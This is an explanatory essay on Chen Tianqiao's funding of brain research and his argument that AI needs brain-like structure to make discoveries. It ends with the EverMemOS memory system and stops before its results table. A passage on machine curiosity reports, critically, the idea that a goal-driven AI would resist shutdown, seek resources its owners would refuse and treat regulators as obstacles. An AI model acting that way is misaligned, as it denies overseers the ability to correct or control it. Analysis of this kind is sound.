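# Chen Tianqiao on brain science as a path to artificial intelligence

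## Chen Tianqiao, the Chen Institute and the work it funds

Chen Tianqiao (Tianqiao Chen in Western order) is a Chinese entrepreneur and philanthropist who made a fortune in computer games and now spends much of it on brain research and artificial intelligence. His company Shanda Interactive Entertainment listed on Nasdaq in 2004, and a year later, at 32, he was the richest person in China, according to Caixin Global's *Gaming Tycoon Chen Tianqiao on His $1 Billion Bet* (2025). He sold the company between 2011 and 2016 and had moved to the United States by 2017. Questions about free will and personal identity, which had occupied him during his games years, drew him to neuroscience. In 2016 he and his wife, Chrissy Luo, founded the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, a non-profit that funds brain research and is usually called the Chen Institute. Early in 2023 he turned to AI as well and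 called the year "Year Zero". He also heads Shanda Group, a private company that invests his money and builds AI businesses.

Chen believes that current AI can only rearrange what people already know, and that AI will need capabilities found in the brain to make scientific discoveries. Readers need a few machine learning terms to understand this claim and the projects that grew out of it.

### Some terms from machine learning

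Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then compares each piece with those before it, calculates which earlier pieces matter most, and mixes in their information. After many rounds of this, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, adds one of these pieces to the text, and repeats the process. The results depend on the model's parameters, which are often many billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Developers usually stop training before they release a model, so an ordinary conversation doesn't change its parameters.

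The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. A conversation from last month has no effect on today's answer unless another program has stored it and puts the relevant part back into the window. Making the window larger takes much more computation, because a standard transformer makes roughly four times as many comparisons when the amount of text doubles.

Scaling means improving AI by increasing parameters, data and computing power. It has worked well, but Chen wants to supplement it. His doubts concern the training distribution, the range of data a model has learned from. A model tends to be less reliable on cases unlike that data, and a scientific discovery may well be such a case. Shanda's *Serial Entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen Presents Vision for “Discoverative” Intelligence at AIAS2025* (2025), the press release for the speech in which Chen set out his views,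 reports that the computer scientist Animashree Anandkumar agreed that AI for science must reach beyond its training data. Anandkumar proposed building in knowledge of physics rather than of the brain.

### The institute's mission

The Chen Institute's stated purpose is to improve human life by understanding how brains perceive, learn and interact with the world. Its *2024 Annual Report* divides this work into three areas. The primary focus is basic research on neurons and the connections between them. The other two are treatment, which covers mental disorders and brain diseases, and "augmentation", which is mostly about connecting brains to computers. The last goal listed under augmentation, however, is to make machines and robots more intelligent by using brain science to design new kinds of learning model that imitate the layered activity of neurons.

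That goal predates Chen's October 2025 speech. The institute wrote the annual report before July 2025, since the report mentions prize winners due that month as still to come. In their foreword, Chen and Luo also wrote that lessons from human intelligence would improve AI, and that better AI would then speed up the study of the brain. By 2026 the institute had added the aim to "advance human-like AI" to the short description of itself on its website, for instance on the page for its *Neuroscience of the Everyday World Conference*.

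The institute had also begun trying to build AI from ideas about the brain a full year before the speech. In October 2024 its internal AI team took first place on the leaderboard of GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, with a system of cooperating AI agents called OMNE. OMNE completed 40.53% of the tasks, against 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4 with plugins. The team had given the agents a long-term memory, which narrowed the search through possible sequences of steps. It drew on the cortical column, a small repeating unit in the brain's outer layer, for the way the agents work together. The scores compare whole systems, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the memory, the search or the use of several agents.

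### Programmes: AI for the brain, and the brain for AI

Researchers can use AI to study the brain, for example to find patterns in recordings from thousands of neurons. They can also use what they know about the brain to design AI, for example by giving a program a memory organised like a human one. Chen's argument is about this second approach, which most of the institute's programmes do not take.

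| Programme | Start | Known sum | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience institute at Caltech | 2016 | $115 million | Basic brain research |
| Caltech centre for data science and AI | 2021 | – | AI to study the brain |
| Shanghai laboratories | – | – | Treating brain and mental illness, partly with AI |
| Prize with *Science* | 2024 | $50,000 a round | AI as a tool in any empirical science |
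| AI-and-science symposium | 2025 | – | Mostly AI as a scientific tool |
| Young Talent Collider (internships) | – | $48,000 per intern | Design of AI, some of it brain-inspired |

The institute's first partner was the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to Caltech Magazine's *Inside Look*, Chen saw a BBC report on the biologist Richard Andersen, who was helping paralysed patients move a prosthetic arm by thought alone. He emailed Andersen, visited for an hour and a half, and came back a month later with Luo. In December 2016 the couple gave $115 million to create the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute for Neuroscience at Caltech, a university institute with nearly the same name as its funder. It began with five research centres, four of them new, under the neurobiologist David Anderson, according to Technology Networks' *Major Neuroscience Initiative Launched*.

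The Chen Institute (2021) announced another centre at Caltech, for data science and AI, on 6 December 2021. Its purpose is to teach rather than to develop new kinds of AI. Neuroscientists now collect very large data sets, such as videos of animal behaviour and recordings of neurons over time, and many have no formal training in analysing them. The centre therefore runs two-week summer schools in data science and machine learning, according to Caltech's *Chen Center for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (DataSAI)*.

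The institute's work in Shanghai focuses on patients. It supports a centre for translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, and two "frontier labs". Mao Ying, the president of Huashan Hospital, leads the laboratory for applied neurotechnology, which works on sleep and brain-computer interfaces. Zhao Min, the president of the Shanghai Mental Health Center, leads the other, which develops AI for diagnosing and treating mental illness. The results that the institute reported from its Shanghai researchers for 2024 are medical. Mao's team cut the time needed to detect an informative mutation in a brain tumour to 1.5 minutes, fast enough to guide a surgeon during the operation. Yu Jintai's team at Huashan found that proteins in the blood can help predict dementia up to 15 years ahead. Hu Tao's team at the company NeuroXess implanted a flexible 256-channel interface that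 let patients control a computer game with brain signals within two days of surgery.

The research pages of the annual report cover 28 items. Several describe using machine learning as a tool, for instance to keep a brain implant readable as its signal fades. Many do not involve AI at all, such as those on newts that regrow limbs or finches that recover their song after brain damage. By a rough count, only one is clearly about the design of an artificial network. In that study, a Caltech laboratory showed that a network can build a map of its surroundings in the game Minecraft by predictive coding, which means learning to predict what it will observe next.

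Some of the institute's teaching leans towards AI design. In July 2024 it ran a four-day course with the University of Tokyo on computation modelled on the nervous system, and that year it also set up an internship with Mengdi Wang of Princeton University on memory in AI. The Chen Scholars programme, begun in 2023, instead supports physician-scientists who bring AI into medicine, at hospitals and universities including the Mayo Clinic and the University of California, San Francisco.

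#### The prize with *Science*

The institute's best-known AI programme after the symposium is an annual prize for early-career scientists, which it awards with the journal *Science* and the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The winner receives $30,000 and up to two runners-up receive $10,000 each. For the current round, open from 1 August to 13 December 2026, entrants must hold a medical degree or doctorate, normally from the past ten years. They must submit a recent peer-reviewed paper and a 1,000-word essay on an advance in an empirical science that AI made feasible. They may not use AI to write the essay. Editors at *Science* screen the essays, and a committee of scientists led by one of the editors picks the winners for scientific quality, clear writing and potential for practical use.

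These rules favour scientists who use AI over those who design it. Somebody who had invented a better memory for language models would have to present it as an advance in an empirical science in order to enter. The first winners, whom the Chen Institute (2025) announced that July, fit the pattern:

- Zhuoran Qiao of the company Chai Discovery won the grand prize for models that predict how proteins move and how they interact with smaller molecules, which is useful in the search for drugs.
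- Aditya Nair of Caltech and Stanford used AI to find lasting patterns of activity across groups of neurons. These patterns encode states such as anger and arousal, and they persist independently of any single neuron.
- Alizée Roobaert of the Flanders Marine Institute combined satellite data with 18 million measurements to map how coastal waters absorb carbon dioxide.

Nair's work is the closest to Chen's own interests, since Chen wants AI to copy the brain's continuous activity, among other things. But Nair made a discovery about brains with the help of AI, and did not build an AI system on the principle.

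The 2026 grand prize went to Sergey Stavisky of the University of California, Davis, for a device that turns brain signals into speech. It is used by a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The device shows his words on a screen, then plays them in a synthetic copy of his former voice. In *2026年AI驱动科学大奖获奖名单公布*, 张 (2026) reported for the newspaper *China Science Daily* that over two years he has used it to produce more than 2.7 million words, over 99% of them correct, and has gone back to full-time work. The result is impressive for one patient, though the implant remains experimental, as Luciano noted in *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*. The runners-up were Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College and Zach Zheng of Washington University in St. Louis.

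#The symposia

The institute held its first symposium on AI and science, AIAS 2025, in San Francisco on 27 and 28 October 2025, in partnership with the computing college of the University of California, Berkeley. The speakers included three Nobel laureates, Jennifer Doudna, David Baker and Omar Yaghi. Talks covered AI models of molecules and materials, automated experiments, the climate, and new designs for memory and reasoning in AI. In April 2026, the organisers published 24 papers from the meeting in the *Proceedings of AI for Accelerated Research Symposium* (2026).

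Chen used the occasion to present "discoverative intelligence", his name for AI that poses its own questions and tests its own hypotheses. The term has since become less closely tied to brain science. The Chen Institute scheduled the successor, AIAS+, for 5 to 7 November 2026, again in San Francisco, and widened its theme to science and society. The call for papers listed eight topics, including simulation, automated research and the safety of scientific AI, and added "discoverative AI" as an emerging direction of interest, without tying it to the brain. The organisers of one workshop on the programme, USC's *Discoverative AI for Neuroscience*, explicitly set it apart from brain-inspired AI. They wrote that their emphasis was on "the reverse direction", the use of modern AI to advance neuroscience, though brain-inspired memory was one of their eight themes.

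More of the institute's programmes support the study of the brain and the use of AI as a scientific tool than support brain-inspired AI. The known funding follows the same pattern, with $115 million for Caltech alone. That balance would reverse if Chen delivered everything he promised in October 2025, because the computing power he pledged is worth almost nine times the Caltech gift.

### Shanda's companies and MiroMind

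Much of the brain-inspired AI linked to Chen comes from outside these programmes. The institute, a non-profit, runs the Spiking Intelligence Lab, which works on networks that signal in brief pulses as neurons do. Shanda, a separate private company, backs commercial ventures such as EverMind, which makes memory software for AI agents. The two organisations are legally separate and have different purposes, but their work overlaps in practice. Shanda's website credits OMNE to both Shanda and the institute, whereas the institute's annual report credits only the institute's team. The institute's *Young Researcher Fellowship* offers to bridge "non-profit fundamental research and commercial innovation" and presents EverMind and another Shanda-backed company, MiroMind, as representative projects. A student who enters through the institute may therefore end up working for one of the companies.

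MiroMind works on reasoning, particularly causal reasoning, which means working out what causes an effect rather than what tends to accompany it. Chen considers this one of the five capabilities necessary for discovery. On its fellowship page, the institute lists the company under large language models and gives it the task of bringing large models to market. Caixin Global reported in December 2025 that MiroMind was ahead of its competitors on benchmarks of causal reasoning, but the claim comes from an AI-generated digest of an interview with Chen that includes neither the names of the benchmarks nor any scores. The digest records what Chen's side was claiming at the time, but it has too little detail to count as evidence that a brain-like approach to causation works better than scaling.

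Chen has since started another AI company, Apodex. On 6 November 2026, TMTPost's *陈天桥最新演讲* ("Chen Tianqiao's latest speech") put its resources at nearly 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and 150 scientists. Apodex is betting on AI that improves itself and on drug research. According to the headline, Chen now expects competition in AI to shift from generating answers to verifying them, giving models that can prove their answers correct an advantage over the largest ones. He remains sceptical about model size, but his emphasis has moved from the brain to proof.

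### The October 2025 pledges

Chen made four commitments at the first symposium, aimed above all at scientists early in their careers:

- more than $1 billion for computing clusters, with priority for experiments on the structure of AI, such as memory systems and causal reasoning;
- research hubs in Silicon Valley, Tokyo, Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore, with others forming in Toronto and Europe;
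- a benchmark to measure AI systems on each of his five capabilities, with the ability to discover as its central score;
- a "PI incubator" (a PI, or principal investigator, is the head of a laboratory), through which doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could run laboratories of their own.

Accounts differ on who is giving the money. Shanda wrote in its press release that Chen himself was committing it, and Caixin Global also described the pledge as Chen's. But David Anderson of Caltech, quoted in Shanda's release, credited the funding to the institute. The source affects whether outsiders can check that the pledge is fulfilled. A gift from the charity should eventually appear in its accounts, but computing power that Chen buys through a private company need not be disclosed, and the company may keep it for its own use.

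The computing power is the hardest of the four to trace. According to the Chen Institute, its fellows can use a "$100M Compute Allocation". That would be a tenth of the billion dollars Chen promised, but the institute does not connect the two, and the page looks like a draft. It is undated, names no fellows and repeats one paragraph beneath a series of stock photographs. Apodex's GPUs are stronger evidence that Chen has spent heavily on computing since the speech, but they belong to a company with commercial aims, and TMTPost's description of them does not indicate that outside researchers can run experiments on them. Neither the allocation nor the GPUs establish that the billion dollars has reached the young scientists Chen said it was for.

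Shanda described six of the hubs as already operating on the day of the announcement. According to its 2024 annual report, the institute was recruiting AI staff and interns in five of those six places, all except Hong Kong. The pledge may therefore have given existing offices a new name and perhaps a new role. The institute names no hub in Toronto or Europe on its pages for fellowships, internships and conferences.

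The material for the November 2026 symposium, where one might have expected a finished benchmark, shows no sign of one. The organisers of AIAS+ invited papers on benchmarks and evaluation in general, and the neuroscience workshop's suggested topics included evaluation frameworks for "discoverative systems", but neither mentioned a benchmark of Chen's. A call for papers would not necessarily announce a benchmark, so a release elsewhere remains possible. Until one appears, Chen's claim that the five capabilities lead to discovery has no agreed test.

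The Chen Institute's *Young Talent Collider* offers 100 paid internships a year, each lasting three months at $100 an hour, or about $48,000 per intern. If every place were filled, wages would total $4.8 million a year. Interns can work on spiking networks, memory systems, virtual worlds or general-purpose AI models, which makes this one of the few programmes at the institute devoted mainly to designing AI. The institute promises them "95% research freedom" and no obligations after graduation. However, interns work with a mentor and do not run the named, independent laboratories that Chen promised doctoral students and postdocs in 2025. The fellowship comes closer, with posts as full-time researchers or help in starting a company, but it does not include such laboratories either.

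## The argument that AI needs the brain's structure

Chen explained these pledges in the speech that announced them, "The Intelligence That Can Discover", which is printed in full in *Tianqiao Chen Unveils Vision of "Discoverative Intelligence" to Redefine AGI* (zhangxinyue, 2025). He began by arguing that human bodies have barely changed since our species appeared, but people have kept extending their powers through invention. He described clothes as a new skin and aircraft as a way for humans to outdo birds. Chen concluded that discovery is now the main engine of human evolution, so AI is most valuable when it helps people discover things, and less so when it speeds up their existing work.

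### What Chen means by discovery

Chen accepts that AI has found new molecules and structures, but he denies that this is discovery in the scientific sense. A drug-search program, for example, may use a known formula for a molecule's energy to pick out stable candidates, and it may well find one that no chemist has seen. But people chose the question, the range of candidates and the formula, so Chen calls the result extrapolation within a search space. He says a true discoverer must also pose problems and understand the principles behind the answers.

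A system with discoverative intelligence, as Chen defines it, builds testable models of the world, proposes hypotheses that evidence could refute, and corrects its own framework by interacting with the world and reflecting on itself. Chen holds that only this deserves the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He likes the definition partly because observers can see a discovery happen but can't see consciousness. But he also requires understanding, which is much harder to observe than a new result, and he offers no way to tell a system that grasps a principle from one that gets the right answer without grasping it.

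Some of the scientists who welcomed the term gave it a milder meaning. In Shanda's press release, Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, applied it to a combination of generative AI, many parallel experiments and "human-guided creativity". John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, spoke of using AI to speed up discovery. People could still choose the questions under either description, so this praise for the term isn't support for Chen's theory.

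### The five capabilities

Chen thinks that scientific discovery is essentially deducing the future, and that only a system organised to handle information over time will stay reliable in conditions unlike its training data. He says current models fit a "snapshot" of the world, while the brain runs continuously and keeps predicting what comes next. He calls the brain's way of working "temporal structure", and an AI built on it "structured temporal intelligence". He says any such system must logically have five capabilities.

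Chen starts with neural dynamics, meaning activity that sustains itself. The brain keeps organising and correcting itself without any input, and an idle mind often produces new ideas. A transformer computes only on request. He says its thinking stops completely once it finishes an answer, and the next answer begins from zero. He believes discovery needs continuous activity because the world is always changing and a system must keep updating with it.

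Long-term memory lets the brain accumulate experience. Chen compares a language model's context window to short-term working memory, since clearing it resets the model. He argues that true learning requires lasting memory. He also values forgetting. A system with limited parameters cannot keep everything, and he thinks choosing what to discard helps it learn to form hypotheses and theories.

Causal reasoning lets a person predict what would happen if conditions changed. Chen says that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text, including text about causes. Suppose doctors at a hospital give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model trained on the hospital's records could correctly predict that patients on the drug die more often, but be wrong about what would happen if everyone took it. Chen regards causal reasoning as the first step beyond the training distribution,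 because a mechanism can still hold where an old correlation fails.

The brain combines perception, memory and prediction into a world model, an internal simulation that people use to rehearse events before they happen. Many current AI models can process images and sound as well as text, but Chen says they still lack a coherent picture of reality. He describes scientific thought as running an experiment about the future inside the brain, which requires such a picture.

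The last capability pairs metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, with intrinsic motivation. People notice when they are unsure, change strategy and pursue questions that nobody set them. AI mostly waits for instructions, so in Chen's view it cannot become an active explorer. He expects curiosity to arise on its own once long-term memory and causal reasoning come together in a world model.

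### Scale or structure

Chen believes that developers must build these capabilities before AI can discover anything, rather than expect them to emerge once a model is large enough. But he also called scaling the most successful engineering path in the history of AI and said that the two approaches are compatible: "Structure is the steering wheel; scale is the engine." He acknowledged that the attempt to build structure might fail, but thought it would still be worthwhile for what it taught people about the brain.

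That concession leaves Chen with the narrower claim that scaling will stop short of discovery unless developers also build the five capabilities on purpose. Showing that scale helps would not refute this claim, but his account of curiosity makes it harder to defend. If motivation can emerge from memory, causal reasoning and a world model without being designed, then causal reasoning or a world model might emerge from training in the same way. Chen needs to explain why they could not, and the speech only lists what models lacked in 2025.

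### Whether AI has to copy the brain

Human brains have the five capabilities and make discoveries, but that doesn't show that every discoverer needs all five, or needs them in the brain's form. Aircraft, Chen's own example, need lift as birds do, but they get it without flapping wings. Likewise, discovery may require some kind of lasting record but not anything like human memory.

The history of AI also counts against him. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that systems which fully exploit computing power had repeatedly beaten systems designed around human knowledge and intuition. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives chess as an example: after the program AlphaZero appeared, a human partner added nothing to a machine's play. The lesson applies only partly to Chen, however, because Sutton's examples count more against building human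 knowledge such as chess strategy into a machine than against giving it a memory to keep what it learns for itself.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much AI still has to learn from their field. One essay in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection argues that the brain has "no exclusive rights" on how to create intelligence. It notes that many recent successes in AI came from moving away from neuroscience, and predicts that the trend will continue. Another looks to the brain for ways to make AI safe, because brains are both flexible and dependable, a combination that engineers have yet to achieve in AI agents. A third suggests that agency, which people take for granted in animals, may be far more complex than AI developers assumed.

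Zhang Xu, the head of the Chinese Neuroscience Society, is more confident that brain-inspired design is the next step. In an interview in *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (冀, 2026), Zhang said that AI took ideas from brain science in the 1950s and 1960s, later relied on internet data and statistics, and has now reached a bottleneck. Zhang's evidence is mostly about energy use. The brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, while an AI system of the same size needs 8 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. This is a good reason to look for more efficient hardware and algorithms, but it has little to do with Chen's claim, because a machine could use far too much electricity and still make discoveries. Zhang also has a stake in brain-inspired AI, having helped to set up several companies in the field.

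### Agents that keep notes

Chen's statement that each answer starts from zero is roughly true of a bare language model, but developers have since built agents around these models that don't start from zero. In August 2026, Anthropic released an annotated record of one of its Claude agents working on mathematics. The agent did its visible thinking in files such as "notes.md" and "proof_thm4.md", while other Claude agents acted as referees. Such files remain after an answer is finished, so an agent can read them and continue its earlier work.

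Chen could reply that a notebook is not the kind of memory he means. The model that reads the notes has the same parameters as the model that wrote them, so, like a person with amnesia who keeps a diary, it can look up what happened but has not become more skilled through the experience. This difference may matter a great deal for research that takes years. But the agent does not start from zero, and for his argument to hold, Chen would have to show that discoveries depend on the difference.

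Chen also complains that transformers cannot keep thinking without prompts, Caixin Global reported in December 2025. But the prompts need not come from a person. In the Anthropic record, they came from another Claude session that was directing the work. A program can restart a model every time it stops, for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The agents' activity still begins with a person, who chose the original task.

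### The mathematics of late 2026

In October 2025, Chen said that the success of scaling had revealed its limits, and that developers could not reach true understanding and discovery with more data and computing power alone. Within about a year, language models had helped to settle some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to a simple estimate, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that it proves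 the right statement and had run it through several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false result.

Alpöge played a large part in the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that this took months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what a model can do by itself.

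The proof of VP ≠ VNP, three days later, involved much less human help. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of figures. The determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can find the determinant quickly. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that any method of calculating the permanent by additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n, the width of the table. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the bounds that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps, where Ω means "at least a constant times" for large n. This grows faster than any fixed power n^c, which equals exp(c log n), because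 (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes c log n for every c. OpenAI reached the same conclusion with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Faisal (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. On the same day, three computer scientists posted a faster algorithm for the classic problem of connecting all the points in a network at the lowest total cost. Aaronson quotes their statement that OpenAI's model had generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention.

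All this is hard to describe as finding new samples in a known space. For decades, researchers had tried to find out how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices must grow with n. Many expected an exponent of 2, the lowest conceivable. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI proved the exponent is exactly 9/4, and that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence in 2. A model that only continued the pattern of expert opinion would have been more likely to produce an argument for 2. In October, OpenAI had also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that OpenAI's proof rested on a "completely new bizarre code".

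Chen said that data and computing power *alone* would fail. The Claude agents' results don't necessarily contradict this, because the agents had notes, referees and a proof checker as well as a large model. But software developers can supply such things without drawing on neuroscience. The results are compatible with the view that structure helps, though much harder to reconcile with Chen's stronger claim that structured temporal intelligence is the necessary path, since the models achieved them without curiosity of their own or the brain's constant activity.

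#### Questions that people had posed

Chen's best reply would be that people had posed all of these questions. Riemann and Valiant each saw a question worth asking, and Chen's definition covers asking questions as well as answering them. This reply preserves an important part of his claim, because none of these proofs is an example of a machine choosing a major new question and opening a field with it.

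It doesn't justify the barrier as Chen first described it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, and nobody denies that Wiles made a discovery. Long proofs also require a mathematician, or a model, to pose many smaller questions along the way. In a modest example of AI departing from the question it was given, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 but found a different result about the zeta function, which is central to the problem. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product and reported that Claude had volunteered to write it up as a paper. In that paper, Claude (2026) still credited a person, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Claude had recognised the value of a result nobody requested, which is part of what Chen wants, though far from all of it.

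Chen could also argue that the model produced the proofs without understanding them, but people's difficulty in following the Riemann proof reveals little about what the model understood. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, remarks that people now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are easier to follow. Aaronson was able to sketch their shared strategy within a day, which is a difficult compression step followed by a standard technique called diagonalisation.

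A further reply is that mathematics is a special case. A proof checker shows immediately whether an argument works, while a biologist may wait months for an experiment's results and then struggle to interpret them. Mathematical truths also don't change over time, so they are a poor test of a theory about deducing the future. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Much of empirical science is harder to test, and Chen's case for causal reasoning and world models remains open there.

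*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a trial that comes closer to the discovery Chen has in mind. Researchers would give an AI only the data available before a breakthrough such as relativity and see whether it reached the same insight. They would have to keep all later science out of the training data, including casual references to it, which is difficult when models learn from vast amounts of text. But the test could distinguish between Chen's theory and its rival. The five capabilities would look unnecessary if an ordinary large model passed, but Chen would have the evidence he now lacks if only a system built around them did.

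### Interpretability and machine curiosity

Chen also promised that people would find structured systems easier to understand. He expects structure to gradually open up the "black box" of AI, and thinks human and artificial minds with a common origin are most likely to work well together. Zhang Xu likewise calls brain-inspired AI transparent and says it avoids the false statements that language models produce.

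A system with a separate memory would let people inspect what it had stored, but copying the brain more closely would not necessarily make the system easier to understand, because the brain is itself a black box. Neuroscientists need machine learning to make sense of their recordings, and The Transmitter asked nine experts about training large models for this purpose. Readable files would not fully explain a system's behavior either. Anthropic's record of its agent includes the agent's notes but omits the model's private reasoning, so readers cannot see everything that led to the notes.

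Chen's hope for spontaneous curiosity is hard to reconcile with this promise. Safety researchers worry about goals that a system develops for itself because nobody can check them in advance. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke at the same symposium, has long warned that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A curious machine would have the same reason, and might also seek computing power or experiments that its owners would refuse. Chen's design also calls for a system that never stops learning, so it may come to behave differently from the version developers tested before release. If it also works without prompts, there is no natural pause in which a person can review its plans.

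Chen did not address these dangers in October, but he came closer in a December essay, which zhangxinyue (2025) published in full in *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen*. In it, he acknowledges that a superintelligent system might remove people because it could not compute the value of a human life. He rejects human control as a solution because he thinks an AI would come to treat its regulators as obstacles. Instead, he wants developers to merge human values into the machine. They would train it on history in the first person, so that it remembered human suffering as its own. They would also build "functional pain" into its reward model, the part of training that scores possible behaviour, and give a victim's suffering an absolute veto.

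In the essay, Chen partly retreats from his speech. In October he expected motivation to need no programming, but by December he wanted programmers to fix the most important motives by hand. The veto would be hard to apply, because almost every large decision causes somebody to suffer. It would forbid approving a vaccine that harms a few people and saves many, unless someone first defined which suffering counts. Training a model to describe a victim's pain as "my pain" also doesn't guarantee that it will act to prevent such pain. Chen reports no experiment on either proposal. Because he has given up on control, people would have no obvious way to correct the machine if its values turned out wrong.

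Nine days later he offered a different reason for optimism in an essay reprinted in PR Newswire's *From Discoverative AI to the Entropy of Tolerance* (2025). He suggests that a perfectly rational AI would keep humans because they supply surprise, as God kept Noah in the Book of Genesis. This protection is weak because it depends on the AI continuing to find people useful. Chen expects AI to sweep away those who only repeat what others say or do mechanical work.

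## Memory modelled on the brain: EverMemOS

An assistant built on a language model may talk with the same person for months and still miss a fact from the first week, because that conversation is no longer in its context window. Hu, Gao and colleagues explain in *EverMemOS* (2026) that a larger window solves only part of the problem, because models often overlook details in the middle of a long text.

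Long-term memory is one of Chen's five capabilities, and his organisations were working on it before he listed them. The Chen Institute described OMNE, the agent system that topped the GAIA leaderboard in October 2024, as a framework for long-term memory. In May 2025 the institute held a workshop on parametric memory, the storage of information in a model's parameters (Chen Institute, 2025). The speakers included the Princeton neuroscientist Kenneth Norman and developers from Mem0 and Letta, which make memory software for AI. They also discussed the main alternative, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches stored text and puts the best matches into the model's context window.

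EverMind, the Shanda company, took the second route with EverMemOS, released as open-source software in November 2025. Qian (2025) reports in *China's EverMind Launches Open-Source Long-Term Memory System for AI Agents* that the developers compared it to the way the brain encodes sensations, indexes them in the hippocampus and stores them in the cortex. They said the design would let AI "think, remember, and grow like a human". In the paper that followed in January 2026, Hu and colleagues are more modest, writing that they borrow organising principles from biology and do not try to simulate neurons.

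### From conversation to answer

EverMemOS works in three stages. Suppose that on 12 March a user called Maya tells her assistant that a doctor has diagnosed her with a peanut allergy, and that she must avoid alcohol until the end of the month because of medication. On 3 April she mentions that she loves Thai food. In June she asks where to take her sister for dinner.

The first stage, "episodic trace formation", takes its name from the engram, the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. A language model reads the conversation a stretch at a time and looks for changes of topic. When Maya moves on from her health, the model rewrites the finished stretch as a short third-person account, with names in place of pronouns. From this account it extracts separate facts, such as "Maya is allergic to peanuts", and predictions with start and end dates, which the paper calls foresight.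 The alcohol ban would get an end date of 31 March. The account, facts, foresight and a record of the source form a MemCell.

The next step, "semantic consolidation", is analogous to the slow process that turns fresh memories into stable knowledge in the cortex. The software converts each MemCell into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the average for each existing group, or MemScene. If the closest group is similar enough, the MemCell joins it; otherwise it starts a new one. To join a group, a MemCell must also be close enough in time to the nearest memory in it, within 30 days in one of the paper's two main tests and within seven days in the other. Maya's allergy and her taste for Thai food, 22 days apart, could share a MemScene under the 30-day limit but not under the seven-day limit. A language model can also summarise the MemScenes into a user profile,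 which separates lasting traits from temporary states and gives more weight to recent information.

The third stage, "reconstructive recollection", draws on the psychological theory that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it. When Maya asks about dinner, EverMemOS ranks all her MemCells by shared words and by similar meaning, merges the two rankings, and selects the ten MemScenes with the best individual matches. It then picks ten accounts from those scenes. A language model checks whether they contain enough to answer the question and, if not, writes two or three new searches, perhaps one for "Maya food allergies". In conversation, the assistant also receives the user profile and any foresight that has not expired. By June the alcohol ban has expired, but the allergy should still be in the profile, so the assistant can suggest a Thai restaurant that cooks without peanuts.

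The second search can find evidence that the first one missed. One test question was whether a man called James lived in Connecticut, which he had never said. The first search found no evidence of his address. The second found that he had adopted a dog from a shelter in Stamford, Connecticut, and the system correctly answered that he probably lived in the state.

### Scores and what produced them

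Hu and colleagues tested EverMemOS mainly on two benchmarks. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about ten long dialogues. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each about a separate history of roughly 115,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to generate answers in the main tests and repeated LoCoMo with the older GPT-4o-mini. They used three language models to grade whether each answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

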